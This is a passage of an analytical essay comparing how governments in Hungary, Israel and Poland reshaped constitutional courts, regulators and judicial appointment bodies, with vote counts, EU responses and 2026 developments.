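Both studies infer votes because the Court does not publish them. They count a judge who wrote no dissent as supporting the result, although judges may disagree without writing one. Both also rely on the researchers' view of which outcome helped the government, which affects the figures for judges in the middle. Szente has Stumpf supporting the government in 45% of cases, while the three organizations put him at about a third. For Péter Szalay the figures are 73% and 57%. In both studies, these two were the least predictable of the new judges, and the other six nearly always backed the government.

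Szente concludes that political orientation is the only convincing explanation. This is slightly overstated because every law in his study came from the same majority, so a judge who believed in deferring to any elected parliament would score as high as a loyal Fidesz supporter. He replies that the opinions show no consistent legal philosophy, which is plausible but rests on his own reading of them. A direct test would need the same judges to rule on another government's laws, but most of them had left the Court by the time voters elected a new government in 2026.

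### The government's defense and the Venice Commission

In June 2012 the government responded to a draft opinion by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The government said that the rules for electing judges had not changed, and that banning re-election and adding judges both protected the court's independence. The rules for the vote in parliament were indeed the same, but the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the rules for nominating judges had changed. Adding judges also seems unlikely to make a court more independent of the government that picked those judges.

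The government gave a stronger reply in 2013, saying that parliament had followed the required procedures, that many EU countries have no constitutional court, and that the Court was still citing its old rulings. These points could all be true without justifying the new nomination rule, since a country with such a court still has to decide who should choose its judges. The government also called the limits on budget review temporary. The constitution applied them only while public debt exceeded half of national income, but a 2011 transitional provision would keep laws passed during that time exempt even after the debt fell.

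Spuller, who had once worked at the Court, gave a more sympathetic account in late 2013. He noted that the original post-communist plans had called for fifteen judges, and that a president elected by parliament has more democratic legitimacy. He conceded that the old committee had protected parliamentary minorities better. He expected the new judges not to behave as "party soldiers", and cited Stumpf, who had prepared an important ruling against the majority. He was right about Stumpf, but the voting studies contradict him on most of the other new judges.

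The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Act CLI of 2011 on the Constitutional Court of Hungary* (2012) was mixed. Diritti Comparati's *The Venice Commission on the new Hungarian Constitutional Court Act*, a summary on a comparative law blog, lists ten positive points and ten negative ones. The Commission found the Act well drafted and welcomed the end of re-election, but it criticized parliament's choice of the Court's president. Its most serious objection was to the budget exemption. The Venice Commission (2011) had warned that financial reasons must not stop the Court from annulling unconstitutional acts. The 2012 opinion also warned that the election procedure did not remove the risk of politicization while the government held two thirds of parliament, and the government did not comment on this point. The opinion's tone seems generous in hindsight, but in June 2012 the new judges were still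 one short of a majority and the Court was still annulling major laws.

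## Hungary's media, central bank, budget and data-protection authorities

Orbán's alliance restructured four other bodies between July 2010 and January 2012, before it had a majority on the Constitutional Court. It merged the media regulators, rewrote the central bank's rules, replaced the experts who checked the budget with office-holders, and abolished the data-protection commissioner's office. Though the alliance had the same two-thirds majority each time, foreign objections kept one of the officials it targeted in office, but only one, the governor of the central bank.

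### Merging the media regulators

Hungary had separate regulators for broadcasting and telecommunications. Under a 1996 law, each parliamentary group nominated a member of the broadcasting board, and members served four years. In July 2010 the alliance amended the constitution and passed a law that merged the two regulators into a National Media and Communications Authority, according to CMS's *Merging of the media authority and the telecom authority*. The heads of both regulators lost their posts.

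The prime minister appointed the new authority's head for nine years. That person automatically became the candidate to chair a five-member Media Council, which parliament elected by a two-thirds majority, also for nine years. According to The Orange Files' *National Media and Infocommunications Authority*, each parliamentary group has one member on the nominating committee, with as many votes as the group has seats. The committee therefore resembled the one that used to nominate constitutional judges, except that members of the earlier committee had equal votes, which gave the opposition a veto.

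Orbán appointed Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, and the other council members were all Fidesz nominees, according to Media Landscapes' *Regulatory authorities*. Kovács and Tóth (2011) write in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* that further legislation extended the council's reach from broadcasting to newspapers and websites and let it impose large fines or permanently close an outlet.

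The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected to four points in the media laws: the duty of balanced coverage, fines on broadcasters based in other member states, registration of media outlets, and a ban on offensive content. Parliament changed all four. None of them concerned how regulators were chosen, so the alliance kept the council it had picked. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, who had only advisory powers, criticized a "politically unbalanced regulatory machinery".

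The alliance did the same nine years later. In December 2019 its majority on the nominating committee rejected every opposition candidate, and parliament elected four more Fidesz nominees. Index's *Top media authority of Hungary ruled by Fidesz for nine more years* (2019) identifies one as a former Fidesz member of the European Parliament and another as a former personal assistant to the speaker of parliament.

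### Surrounding the central bank's governor

András Simor had become governor of the central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), under the previous government, and his term ran until March 2013. EU rules let a government dismiss a central bank governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The alliance had neither ground, so it changed the central bank law instead. The Budapest lawyer Gárdos (2012) counts ten amendments in two years, mostly about governance, appointments and pay. One capped the sitting governor's salary.

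The bank's Monetary Council, which sets interest rates, had seven members, and the four outsiders outnumbered the governor and two deputies. At the end of 2010 parliament took away the governor's right to nominate two of the outsiders, and in March 2011 it filled all four seats itself. In January 2012 the council left its main rate at 7% when markets expected an increase, and Gárdos reports that the outside members were widely assumed to have resisted one.

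A new law passed on December 30, 2011 allowed the council to grow to nine members and raised the number of deputy governors from two to three. It also moved the governor's executive powers to the council and a revived executive board. The European Central Bank (ECB), which must see such laws in draft, had objected eight days earlier. The ECB (2011) found no sign that the government had considered whether the bank needed more members, and worried that the government would use the new seats to influence decisions. By then the government already had a simple majority, with four of seven votes. Two more supporters would have given it six of nine, enough to keep its majority if one defected.

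A constitutional provision that parliament adopted the same day was a greater threat to Simor. It provided for merging the central bank with the Financial Supervisory Authority, which supervised banks and insurers, under a new president. Simor would have stayed on as a vice-president. The ECB said that placing someone above him would breach the limits on dismissing a governor, because he would lose his authority when neither of the permitted grounds for dismissal applied. It also complained that Hungary had not sent it the draft.

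Hungary was asking the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a credit line of 15 to 20 billion euros. Orbán still refused a request from Commission president José Manuel Barroso to postpone the central bank law, EUbusiness (2011) reported. EU and IMF officials broke off preliminary talks and left Budapest early. When markets reopened after the holidays, the forint fell to a record low of 324 to the euro. Budapest Business Journal's *Financial wedding* says this forced the government to retreat.

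On January 17, 2012, the Commission opened an infringement procedure, which begins with a formal letter and can end before the EU's court. That April the government sent parliament a bill to amend the central bank law and the constitutional provision. The Hungarian Government's *The Government is committed to resolve all issues raised* said that only the pay of the governor and his deputies remained in dispute. The merger plan was withdrawn, but the alliance kept some of its other changes. The law still allowed three deputy governors in 2013, and the council could still have nine members in 2020.

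After Simor served out his term, Orbán replaced him with György Matolcsy, the economy minister. Within months, the Budapest Business Journal described the Monetary Council as made up entirely of Fidesz's choices. The government revived the merger the same year. This time the ECB welcomed it and objected only to matters such as the short timetable and the funding of supervision, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *ECB cites concerns over MNB-PSzÁF merger*.

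The ECB was still enforcing the same rule, which a merger that demoted nobody did not break. That rule protected the governor's mandate but left the government free to choose the next governor, so it delayed Orbán's control of the post by a little over a year. It gave the rest of the Monetary Council less protection. In its 2012 opinion on the government's proposed amendments, the MNB suggested allowing the dismissal of council members only on the two grounds that already applied to governors.

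### Replacing the budget experts

The Fiscal Council was new when the alliance took office. Parliament had created it in November 2008, during a financial rescue by the EU and the IMF, to publish independent forecasts and estimate the cost of proposed laws. The president of the republic, the central bank's governor and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one of its three members, and parliament elected all three unanimously. Members could not have been active in a party or held political office in the previous four years. Terms lasted nine years and were not renewable. The council had its own staff but could not block a budget.

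*Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits 2011), by the former chair of Hungary's Fiscal Council, describes the council's conflicts with two governments. The council had criticized the outgoing Socialist government several times for weakening the rules on fiscal transparency. In November 2010 it called the medium-term forecasts in Orbán's first full budget grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament responded by proposing to cut the council's funding to a small fraction of what it had requested. Before the end of the year, the government, which said it was saving money, had parliament abolish the council's staff, remove its three experts and change its membership.

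The new council's three part-time members are the governor of the central bank, the president of the State Audit Office, and a chair whom the president of the republic appoints for six years. The first chair was Zsigmond Járai, finance minister in Orbán's first government. The audit office's president had been a Fidesz member of parliament until the alliance elected him to that post in 2010. These two could outvote Simor, the central bank governor, whom the government was trying to push aside.

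This council had no staff, and at first it could only comment on the budget and recommend that parliament pass or reject it. From January 2012, as a check on public debt, the new constitution required the council's consent before parliament could adopt a budget. The experts never had such a veto. If parliament failed to pass a budget by the end of March, the president of the republic could dissolve it, so a council hostile to a new government could help to force an early election. A 2026 amendment ended the council's veto.

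### Abolishing the data-protection commissioner

Parliament elected the data-protection commissioner, an ombudsman, by a two-thirds vote. András Jóri had held the post since 2008, and his six-year term ran until 2014. On January 1, 2012, a new national authority replaced his office, and he lost his job. The prime minister proposed Attila Péterfalvi to head the authority, and the president of the republic appointed him for nine years. Péterfalvi was well qualified, having been commissioner until 2007, but the prime minister now made a choice that had required a two-thirds majority in parliament.

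Hungary could have reorganized the office without removing Jóri by adopting a transitional rule that made him head of the new authority until 2014. The European Commission (2012) said the government had given no valid reason for not doing so. The Commission also objected that the president could dismiss the new head, on the prime minister's proposal, on grounds that were too broad and vague. The government offered to change those grounds but did not offer Jóri his job back.

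The law clearly supported the Commission. An EU directive required data-protection authorities to act with "complete independence", and the EU's court had already enforced that requirement against Germany (Domokos 2012, *European Commission investigates the independence of Hungary's new data protection authority*). The court also ruled against Hungary in 2014, but Jóri never returned to office.

### Long terms after a lost election

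Long terms are a standard protection against capture. Kopits says the old Fiscal Council's nine-year terms helped make it independent, because they lasted longer than two parliamentary terms and members did not have to please the government of the day. The alliance also gave its own media regulators nine-year terms, and the new constitution gave the president of the audit office a twelve-year term. A government could defend these terms as good practice.

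But the effect of a long term depends on who made the appointment. The experts on the Fiscal Council had three different nominators and every party voted for them, so their terms protected them from all politicians about equally. The Media Council's members owed their seats to one party. While that party governed, their long terms made little difference, because it had no wish to remove them. Once it lost an election, those terms would stop the new government from replacing them. Kovács and Tóth warned in 2011 that the nine-year terms could keep the alliance's appointees in office even if it lost its majority at the next election.

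The two-thirds rule for choosing successors makes the problem worse. The alliance lengthened the chief prosecutor's term from six years to nine and raised the vote needed to elect one from a simple majority to two thirds. If parliament could not reach two thirds when the term ended, the sitting prosecutor would stay in office. An opposition that narrowly won the 2014 election would have faced a hostile Media Council until 2019 and a president of the State Audit Office with a vote on its budget until 2022.

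The Media Council's seats also fell vacant together, so whoever then held two thirds of parliament could fill them all for nine years. Staggered terms might have helped, because Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015 and did not regain it until 2018. Filling a vacancy in those years would have required votes from outside the governing alliance.

When the alliance did lose, in April 2026, the council elected in 2019 still had more than two and a half years to serve. Tisza did not have to wait, because it had itself won the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to pass a new media law. *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) reports that the law ended the council members' mandates on June 27. *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (CPJ, 2026), from a press-freedom group that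 broadly supports the changes, criticizes the government for passing the law without meaningful public consultation.

### Whether EU law made the difference

Kopits thinks binding EU law explains why the central bank governor, Simor, survived and the Fiscal Council did not. Writing before the merger plan, he said earlier attempts to remove Simor had failed because the ECB opposed them as contrary to the EU treaties. No EU rule protected fiscal councils, and he believed probably only such a rule could have saved his. Kopits had a stake in the matter, but we can partly test his explanation against the cases of the media and data-protection authorities.

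| Target | EU rule protecting it | Hungary seeking a loan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media regulators, 2010 | None that the Commission invoked on appointments | No | Lost office |
| Fiscal Council, 2010 | None | No | Lost office |
| Data-protection commissioner, 2012 | "Complete independence" | Yes | Lost office |
| Central bank governor, 2011–12 | Dismissal on two grounds only | Yes | Served full term |

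The media case supports the view that a binding rule helps protect an institution. Hungary's parliament gave way on the four points where the Commission claimed a breach of EU law, but kept the appointment rules, where the Commission had claimed no breach. Protests and a poor market reaction had not saved the Fiscal Council. But the data-protection commissioner lost his office even though a binding rule protected him, so such a rule is not enough on its own.

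Timing is one likely reason the central bank dispute was easier to settle than the one over Jóri. When the Commission opened its procedure, Jóri had been out of office for 16 days, while Simor was still governor and the merger had not happened. The government could satisfy the ECB by dropping a plan, but to satisfy the Commission about Jóri it would have had to remove the successor it had just appointed.

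Money may also explain why Simor kept his post as central bank governor. Hungary wanted a loan in both cases, but the lenders were more worried about the central bank. The IMF's *2011 Article IV Report Hungary* (2012) said that the proposed changes to the bank's governance "raise serious concerns", and investors were selling the currency. The dispute over the governor's pay suggests that EU law had limited force even at the central bank. The Commission treated the pay cap as a means of pressure on him, yet the government left that dispute open while it settled the others. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the law from that of pressure on the currency, but the ECB's objection at least gave the lenders a precise demand to make.

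The European Media Freedom Act, a binding EU law that only Hungary's government had opposed, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission opened a procedure against Hungary that December, according to Telex's *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media* (2025). Voters removed the government four months later, before the rules could be tested. Until then, pressure over appointments had come mostly from bodies that could only make recommendations, such as PACE, which in September 2025 was still asking Hungary to shorten the term of the media authority's president.

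The rules that kept Simor in office now protect an Orbán appointee. Mihály Varga, a longtime ally of Orbán, became governor in March 2025 for six years. In May 2026 he was the only senior Orbán appointee whom the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had not promised to replace, according to a Bloomberg story in Investor.bg's *Унгарският гуверньор сигнализира, че няма да пречи на Мадяр*. *Varga Mihály éles határvonalat húzott a parlamentben, itt a jegybankelnök nyolc pontja* (Németh, 2026) describes his report to parliament on October 14, when he was still governor. *Róna Péter tudja, miért tartja posztján Varga Mihályt Magyar Péter* (László, 2026) reports that the economist Péter Róna thinks Magyar is keeping him to avoid uncertainty in the markets. Róna may be right, but removing Varga would also raise the legal objection that protected Simor, so Varga's survival does not show whether the markets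 or the law kept him in office either.

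## Israel's Judicial Selection Committee, 2023 to 2026

Orbán's alliance began its takeover of Hungary's Constitutional Court by changing who nominated the judges. The dispute in Israel has mainly been about that step. A nine-member Judicial Selection Committee appoints every judge in the country, so whoever controls it will control the courts as judges retire. In 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government tried to give itself a majority on the committee and had to stop. In 2025 it passed a milder law that shares control with the opposition, and a new parliamentary majority is now trying to repeal that law.

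### Nine members and seven votes

For decades, the committee's nine seats went to three Supreme Court justices, two ministers, two members of the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and two representatives of the Israel Bar Association. The justice minister chairs the committee. By tradition, one of the two Knesset members comes from the opposition, so the governing coalition usually has three of the nine votes.

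Judges and lawyers held five of the committee's nine seats. Until 2008 five votes were enough for any appointment, so they could in principle have filled the Supreme Court against the wishes of every politician on the committee. A 2008 amendment raised the threshold for Supreme Court appointments to seven. The amendment was meant to encourage consensus and give politicians more influence, according to *Israel’s Renewed Judicial Overhaul*, an Israel Democracy Institute paper by two researchers who oppose the government's plans. In 1995 the Court had asserted a power to strike down laws that conflicted with the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's partial constitution.

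If a committee has n members and needs t votes to appoint a candidate, the smallest group that can block one has n − t + 1 members, which here is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. The three justices can therefore block anyone if they vote together, and so can the coalition's three members. Even together, the two groups have only six votes, one short of the seven needed to appoint someone.

The justices and the coalition have the same number of members, so changing the threshold affects both equally. If the threshold were six votes, blocking would take four members, and the coalition would lose its veto along with the justices. To end the justices' veto and keep its own, a government must either change the committee's seats or write a rule that names the groups whose consent is required.

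### The plans of 2023

Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced his plan on January 4, 2023, a week after the government took office. The plan went through three versions in three months, and each would have given the coalition a majority on the committee.

| Version | Seats | Coalition | Opposition | Judges | Bar | Votes needed for the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules since 2008 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
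| January 2023 draft | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Simple majority |
| February 2023 bill | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Simple majority |
| March 2023 bill | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Simple majority for the first two seats |
| March 2025 law | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5, with one from each political side |

The coalition's politicians choose public representatives or lawyers to fill some of its seats. Israel Hayom's *Judicial reform bills pass first Knesset vote after raucous debate* (2023) reports that the February version passed its first reading by 63 votes to 47, together with a bill to stop the Supreme Court from striking down Basic Laws. The March version was a partial retreat. It would have let the coalition choose the next two Supreme Court justices, as The Algemeiner's *Israel’s Government Prepares Judicial Selection Bill for Final Votes* (2023) reports, but later appointments in the same Knesset would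 have needed support from outside the coalition. Two is a modest number on a court of fifteen, but a government that won several elections could have appointed two justices in each term.

Hundreds of thousands of people joined weekly protests. In late March Netanyahu dismissed his defense minister, Yoav Gallant, who had called for a halt to the legislation. The demonstrations grew, and Netanyahu suspended it and later reversed the dismissal. The government set the plan aside after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and the war that followed.

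The suspended bill had already passed its first reading and was ready for its final votes, so in January 2025 the government could amend it instead of starting again.

### The unfilled seats

While the bill was suspended, Levin used the powers he already had. In 2023 he said he would not convene the committee unless its composition changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to replace Bar Association passes preliminary Knesset vote*. The committee eventually met, and by early 2025 it had appointed 168 judges to the lower courts, where five votes are enough, but none to the Supreme Court.

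Levin wanted to appoint Aviad Bakshi and Raphael Bitton, two conservative academics who had helped design the 2023 plan, and he blamed the justices' veto for blocking them. But the Israel Democracy Institute says that all six members from outside the coalition opposed them. With three votes of nine, they would have lost under a simple majority rule too. The seven-vote rule did mean that nobody else could be appointed without Levin's agreement.

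The vacancies still helped his side because the first three justices to retire were all liberals, which made the Court more conservative without any appointments. Kosař and Šipulová would call this "emptying".

Levin also tried to control who would lead the Court. When its president, Esther Hayut, retired in October 2023, custom required the committee to replace her with the longest-serving justice. The coalition could not block that vote, which needed only a simple majority, but Levin, as chair, could keep it off the agenda. The longest-serving justice, first Uzi Vogelman and then Yitzhak Amit, ran the Court as acting president. The Court ruled against Levin in September 2024 and ordered him that December to hold a vote. On January 26, 2025, the committee elected Amit president by a unanimous vote of five members. The three coalition members stayed away, and Amit did not vote on his own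 appointment.

Levin refused to recognize Amit as president, and in June 2026 the Court ordered him to cooperate with Amit on matters that need both of them, including judicial appointments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Levin must cooperate with Isaac Amit, High Court rules*. By then the Court had four empty seats. Five more justices will retire if the new Knesset serves a full term, according to The Times of Israel's *A voter’s guide to judicial reform*. The selection committee during that term could therefore choose a majority of the Court, nine of its fifteen justices.

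A chair who decides when a committee meets can stop it from voting at all, so no voting threshold would have prevented this. After 15 months, the Court's orders led to the appointment of a president but no new justices.

### The law of March 2025

Levin wrote the new version with Gideon Sa'ar, a former justice minister with a more moderate reputation. The Knesset passed it on March 27, 2025 by 67 votes to 1. The opposition boycotted the vote, which explains the wide margin, and its leaders promised to abolish the law in the next government, according to i24NEWS's *Knesset passes controversial judicial reform, alters selection committee*.

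Under the law, two lawyers qualified to sit on the Supreme Court replace the bar's representatives. The coalition's Knesset members choose one and the opposition's choose the other. This gives the coalition four votes, the opposition two and the justices three. A Supreme Court appointment needs five votes, including at least one from the coalition and one from the opposition.

| Who supports the candidate | Old rules | 2025 law |
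|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the justices | 6 votes, blocked | 6 votes, appointed |
| Everyone except the coalition | 6 votes, blocked | 5 votes but none from the coalition, blocked |
| Everyone except the opposition | 8 votes, appointed | 7 votes but none from the opposition, blocked |
| The coalition and one opposition member | 4 votes, blocked | 5 votes, appointed |

So the justices lose their veto, the coalition keeps its own, and the opposition gains one. The coalition's veto is stronger than the opposition's. The coalition needs to win over only one of the opposition's two members, while the opposition has to persuade one of the coalition's four and also find two more votes.

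The justices still have some influence. If all three back a candidate, one vote from each political side is enough, so the justices can help moderate politicians bypass their own hardliners. But if the two sides make a deal, the justices can't stop them.

For the lower courts, five votes are still enough, but they must now include at least one judge, one coalition member and one opposition member. Karmel points out in *In preliminary vote, Knesset backs repeal of law* that each of these three groups can now veto an appointment, which none could do before. A judge who angers either political side may therefore never be promoted.

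More vetoes make deadlock more likely, so the law includes a procedure for breaking it, which the committee can use once in each Knesset. In the version that Levin and Sa'ar proposed, the procedure applies after at least two Supreme Court seats have been empty for a year. The coalition and the opposition each submit a list of three candidates, and each picks one name from the other's list. In the law as The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes it, the committee's other members choose from each list, and if they don't choose in time, the side that wrote the list can eventually choose from it.

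This last step weakens the requirement to compromise. A side that refuses every moderate candidate for a year can submit three hardliners and be sure of getting one. Levin could place Bakshi or Bitton this way even if every other committee member opposed them. The damage is limited because the procedure fills only two seats per Knesset, one for each side. But those two justices would probably be the most partisan on the Court.

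### Voting for a rule that starts later

The 2023 bills would have taken effect at once, and the coalition knew that it would benefit. The 2025 law was to apply only from the next Knesset, after an election that most polls showed the coalition losing. Because its members might soon be in opposition, they had reason to want the opposition to have a veto on the committee.

The law's delayed start may be why the coalition accepted a much more balanced design than in 2023. The coalition also had reason to avoid another wave of protests, and Sa'ar had long favored broad agreement on judicial reform. Still, Levin probably would not have given the opposition a veto if the law had taken effect immediately.

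The delay also gave politicians who expected to do better under the new rules a reason to leave seats empty under the old ones. At the Supreme Court hearing on the law, Justice Dafna Barak-Erez said this was already happening. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul* reports that she thought it obvious that politicians would rather wait a few months than fill seats under the old rules.

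### Eleven justices on their own selection

The Supreme Court has received nine petitions to strike down the law, and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara agrees with the petitioners. All eleven sitting justices heard the case on June 21, 2026. They had already issued a conditional order requiring the Knesset and the government to justify the law.

The Court had struck down part of a Basic Law only once, in January 2024, when it annulled another part of the 2023 program by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen justices agreed that the Court had the power to do this in extreme cases. The petitioners therefore have to show that the new committee damages the core of Israel's democratic system.

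Amit warned that within 15 years "judges selected only by political actors" would fill the bench, according to The Jerusalem Post. Justice Alex Stein suggested that a district judge hoping for promotion under the new system might need to "find favor in the eyes of politicians". Justice Yael Willner asked whether the deadlock procedure would encourage each side to wait for its own candidate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*.

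In its written reply, the Knesset said the justices were asking the wrong question, because even if they preferred the old committee, that did not entitle them to annul a Basic Law. It also called the predictions of paralysis speculative, since the new committee had not begun work. Levin went further on the day of the hearing and told the public that any ruling against the amendment would be void, according to the Israeli news site Walla.

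The justices have an obvious conflict of interest. The old committee chose all of them, and three of the eleven sit on it and would lose their veto under the law. A judge with such a stake would ordinarily step aside, but no neutral judge is available here, because the law also changes how lower-court judges are promoted. If every judge withdrew, the Knesset could write any selection rule, including one that let the prime minister choose the whole bench. Courts in many countries accept that a judge with an interest may hear a case when nobody else can.

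That principle allows the Court to decide, but it doesn't make the decision impartial. The Knesset's narrow test would help, because the justices would have to find severe damage to democracy rather than simply compare two committees. But a court that applies the test to one amendment at a time could uphold each of them and miss their combined effect. Navot argues in *An Overview of Israel’s ‘Judicial Overhaul’* that the danger of such a program comes from this combined effect, and that no single law in it is fatal to democracy.

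The Court had still not ruled on the law when the new Knesset took it up in November 2026. The justices may never have to rule if the Knesset repeals it first.

### Whether judges should veto their successors

The best argument for the 2025 law is that sitting judges should not be able to decide who joins them. Simcha Rothman, who steered the law through committee, calls a judicial veto over appointments "the opposite of democracy" in a speech quoted by Rosenberg (2026) in *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms*. A court that has greatly enlarged its own powers could use the veto to keep out anyone who thinks it went too far, and voters would have no way to correct this. The law also requires a vote from the opposition's side for every Supreme Court appointment outside the deadlock procedure, so it doesn't hand the courts to the government. Hungary's old nominating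 committee protected the opposition in much the same way.

Supporters also had reasons for removing the bar's representatives from the committee. The representatives answer to lawyers who appear before the judges the committee promotes, and one past representative was suspected of trading appointments for a bribe. The justices asked why lawyers chosen by politicians would have fewer conflicts of interest. The Knesset answered that the bar's representatives were especially exposed to such conflicts because practicing lawyers elect them. That is a fair point about the bar, but it doesn't explain why politicians had to choose the replacements.

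Opponents reply that the Court never chose its own members under the old system, because the justices could block a candidate but needed four other committee members to appoint one. They argue that the new law takes away the justices' power to insist on professional quality, and that each side will probably accept the other's partisan candidate in exchange for its own. The Knesset's lawyers came close to conceding this. They wrote that even if standards fell, lawmakers could accept the decline in return for greater public trust and a more diverse bench, though they stressed that the argument was hypothetical.

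Rothman is right that a permanent veto for sitting justices is hard to defend in principle, and few democracies give their top judges one. But ending it did not require a deadlock procedure that rewards obstruction, or a veto for each political side over every magistrate's promotion. Those two provisions make judges more dependent on politicians than the loss of the justices' veto does.

### The repeal bill

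In the election of October 27, 2026, Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats and its opponents, including the Arab parties, won 67. Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, leads the largest part of the new majority but has been unable to form a government because most party leaders refuse to govern with the Arab parties. Netanyahu remains caretaker prime minister, but the majority can still pass laws. It elected its own speaker on November 17 and, until a government takes office, also controls the committee that sets the Knesset's agenda.

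The repeal bill would restore the committee's old membership and voting rules. It passed its preliminary reading on November 18 by 63 votes to 47 and its first reading on November 30 by 60 to 43, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset approves in 1st reading repeal of politicization of Judicial Selection Committee*. It must pass two more votes, and time is short because Eisenkot's mandate to form a government ends on December 6. Fakti's *The Knesset Takes a Step Toward Repealing Netanyahu’s Reform* notes that he can ask for another 14 days, after which the president could give the mandate to Netanyahu.

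Members of the outgoing government object to the haste. Levin complained that the special committee had not heard him, and asked the Knesset's legal adviser to declare the process invalid. According to Arab 48, his complaints could become the basis for petitions against the repeal, which would put the selection committee's rules before the same justices again. Gur Bligh, a Knesset legal adviser, said that the process was not the preferred way to make major institutional changes but that no law forbade it. According to a summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Judiciary*, the institute's Amir Fuchs defends the speed because the repeal keeps arrangements whose effects are already well known. His argument is reasonable, although the law formally took effect when this Knesset's term began.

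The repeal would also help the parties voting for it. If Eisenkot became prime minister under the 2025 law, he could not fill any of the four empty seats by an ordinary vote without support from Netanyahu's side. Under the old rules, his coalition would have three votes and could reach seven with the three justices and one bar representative, without the opposition. Such a majority is plausible because the justices and the bar both opposed Levin's program. But the parties promised the repeal in March 2025, long before they knew who would win, which makes it less likely that this advantage was their main motive.

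A simple majority in the Knesset can replace either version of the committee. Sixty votes, half of the Knesset, were enough to advance a change to a Basic Law because 17 members were absent. Eisenkot's party, Yashar, says it wants to require a special majority for such changes, which Israel has never done as a general rule. During the committee debate on November 30, Sa'ar warned that if the Knesset cut down a moderate reform, "much more radical proposals will follow". A future coalition could pass them by simple majority without having to offer the opposition a veto.

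## Poland's and Pakistan's judicial appointment bodies

Israel's coalition had to give up its plan for a majority on the committee that chooses judges. Governments in Poland and Pakistan carried out similar plans.

A government that enlarges a court gains a fixed number of appointments once. If it takes over the selection body, it influences every later appointment, often on every court in the country. The courts stay the same size, so opponents have no number to campaign against, like the fifteen justices in Roosevelt's plan. The new selectors have to wait for vacancies, but these arise all the time in a judiciary of thousands.

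### Poland's unnamed electors

Poland's president can appoint a judge only if the National Council of the Judiciary recommends the candidate, according to naTemat's *Sejm wybrał członków KRS, ale najpierw awantura. Nagle padł cytat z... Dumbledore'a*. The 1997 constitution gives the council 25 members.

| Members | Seats | Who chose them before 2018 | Who has chosen them since |
|---|---|---|---|
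| Judges | 15 | Judges | The Sejm, parliament's lower house |
| Sejm deputies | 4 | The Sejm | The Sejm |
| Senators | 2 | The Senate | The Senate |
| Justice minister | 1 | Sits by office | Sits by office |
| President's representative | 1 | The president | The president |
| Heads of the two top courts | 2 | Sit by office | Sit by office |

Under Article 187 of the constitution, the Sejm picks the four deputies and the Senate picks the two senators. The article lists the courts the fifteen judges must come from but not who elects them, and it leaves the election procedure to statute. This silence can be read as permission for parliament to decide who elects the judges, or as a sign that the drafters, who explicitly gave the Sejm four seats, probably did not intend it to fill the judges' fifteen seats as well.

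The Constitutional Tribunal took the second view in 2007, when it said that judges elect the judge-members. In June 2017, after the governing party, Law and Justice (PiS), had filled the disputed seats on the Tribunal, the packed court resolved the gap in the constitution by adopting the first view.

PiS had a majority in both houses but not the two thirds of the Sejm needed to amend the constitution. In December 2017 parliament instead passed an ordinary law that moved the election of the council's fifteen judge-members to the Sejm. The law also ended the sitting judge-members' terms early, although the constitution sets a term of four years. One of those members later won at the European Court of Human Rights, in *Grzęda v. Poland*. After the Sejm elected replacements in March 2018, politicians held or filled 23 of the council's 25 seats, up from eight.

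The 2017 law changed who filled fifteen seats on the council. By most estimates, around 3,000 judges in a judiciary of about 10,000 were appointed or promoted through the new council within a few years.

### The test in *A.K.*

In November 2019 the EU's top court ruled on whether judges chosen this way are independent. The case, *A.K.*, began when three judges challenged their early retirement under a lowered retirement age. A new law sent such disputes to the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber, and the council had selected all of that chamber's members. Another chamber of the Supreme Court asked the EU court whether the Disciplinary Chamber was an independent tribunal.

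The EU court did not answer yes or no. It set a test for the Polish judges to apply: they had to ask whether the way the chamber came into being, its features and the way its members got their posts could give people legitimate doubts about its neutrality and its freedom from political influence. Appointment by a president is not a problem in itself. A council can make such appointments more objective, but only if the council is itself independent enough of parliament and the executive. To judge that, the Polish court was to consider

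- the early end of the previous members' terms,
- the move from election by judges to election by parliament,
- any irregularities in how the new members were chosen,
- how the council actually did its job of protecting judicial independence,
- and whether anyone could challenge its choices in court.

No single factor had to be decisive, so election by parliament could be acceptable on its own and still count against the chamber in combination with the other factors. This answered the Polish government's usual defense, that Spain's parliament also elects judges to its judicial council. If the chamber failed the test, Polish courts had to disregard the rule that sent cases to it.

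That December the Supreme Court's labor chamber applied the test and found that the council was not independent and the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court. In January 2020 three chambers of the Supreme Court went further, ruling in a joint resolution that any Supreme Court bench that included a judge appointed through the new council was improperly composed. A lower-court bench with such a judge was improperly composed only if the flawed appointment had compromised its independence in that case. The government's majority passed a law to discipline judges who questioned their colleagues' appointments, and the Constitutional Tribunal declared the resolution unconstitutional.

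*A.K.* was a sensible ruling on one chamber but difficult to extend to a whole judiciary. Its test requires only reasonable doubt, not proof of bias, so even a fair judge can fail it. Each court applies the test to the facts before it, and two courts can disagree. Someone who got a divorce or won a debt claim before a judge appointed in 2019 could not be certain the judgment would stand.

### Restoring the council without a new law

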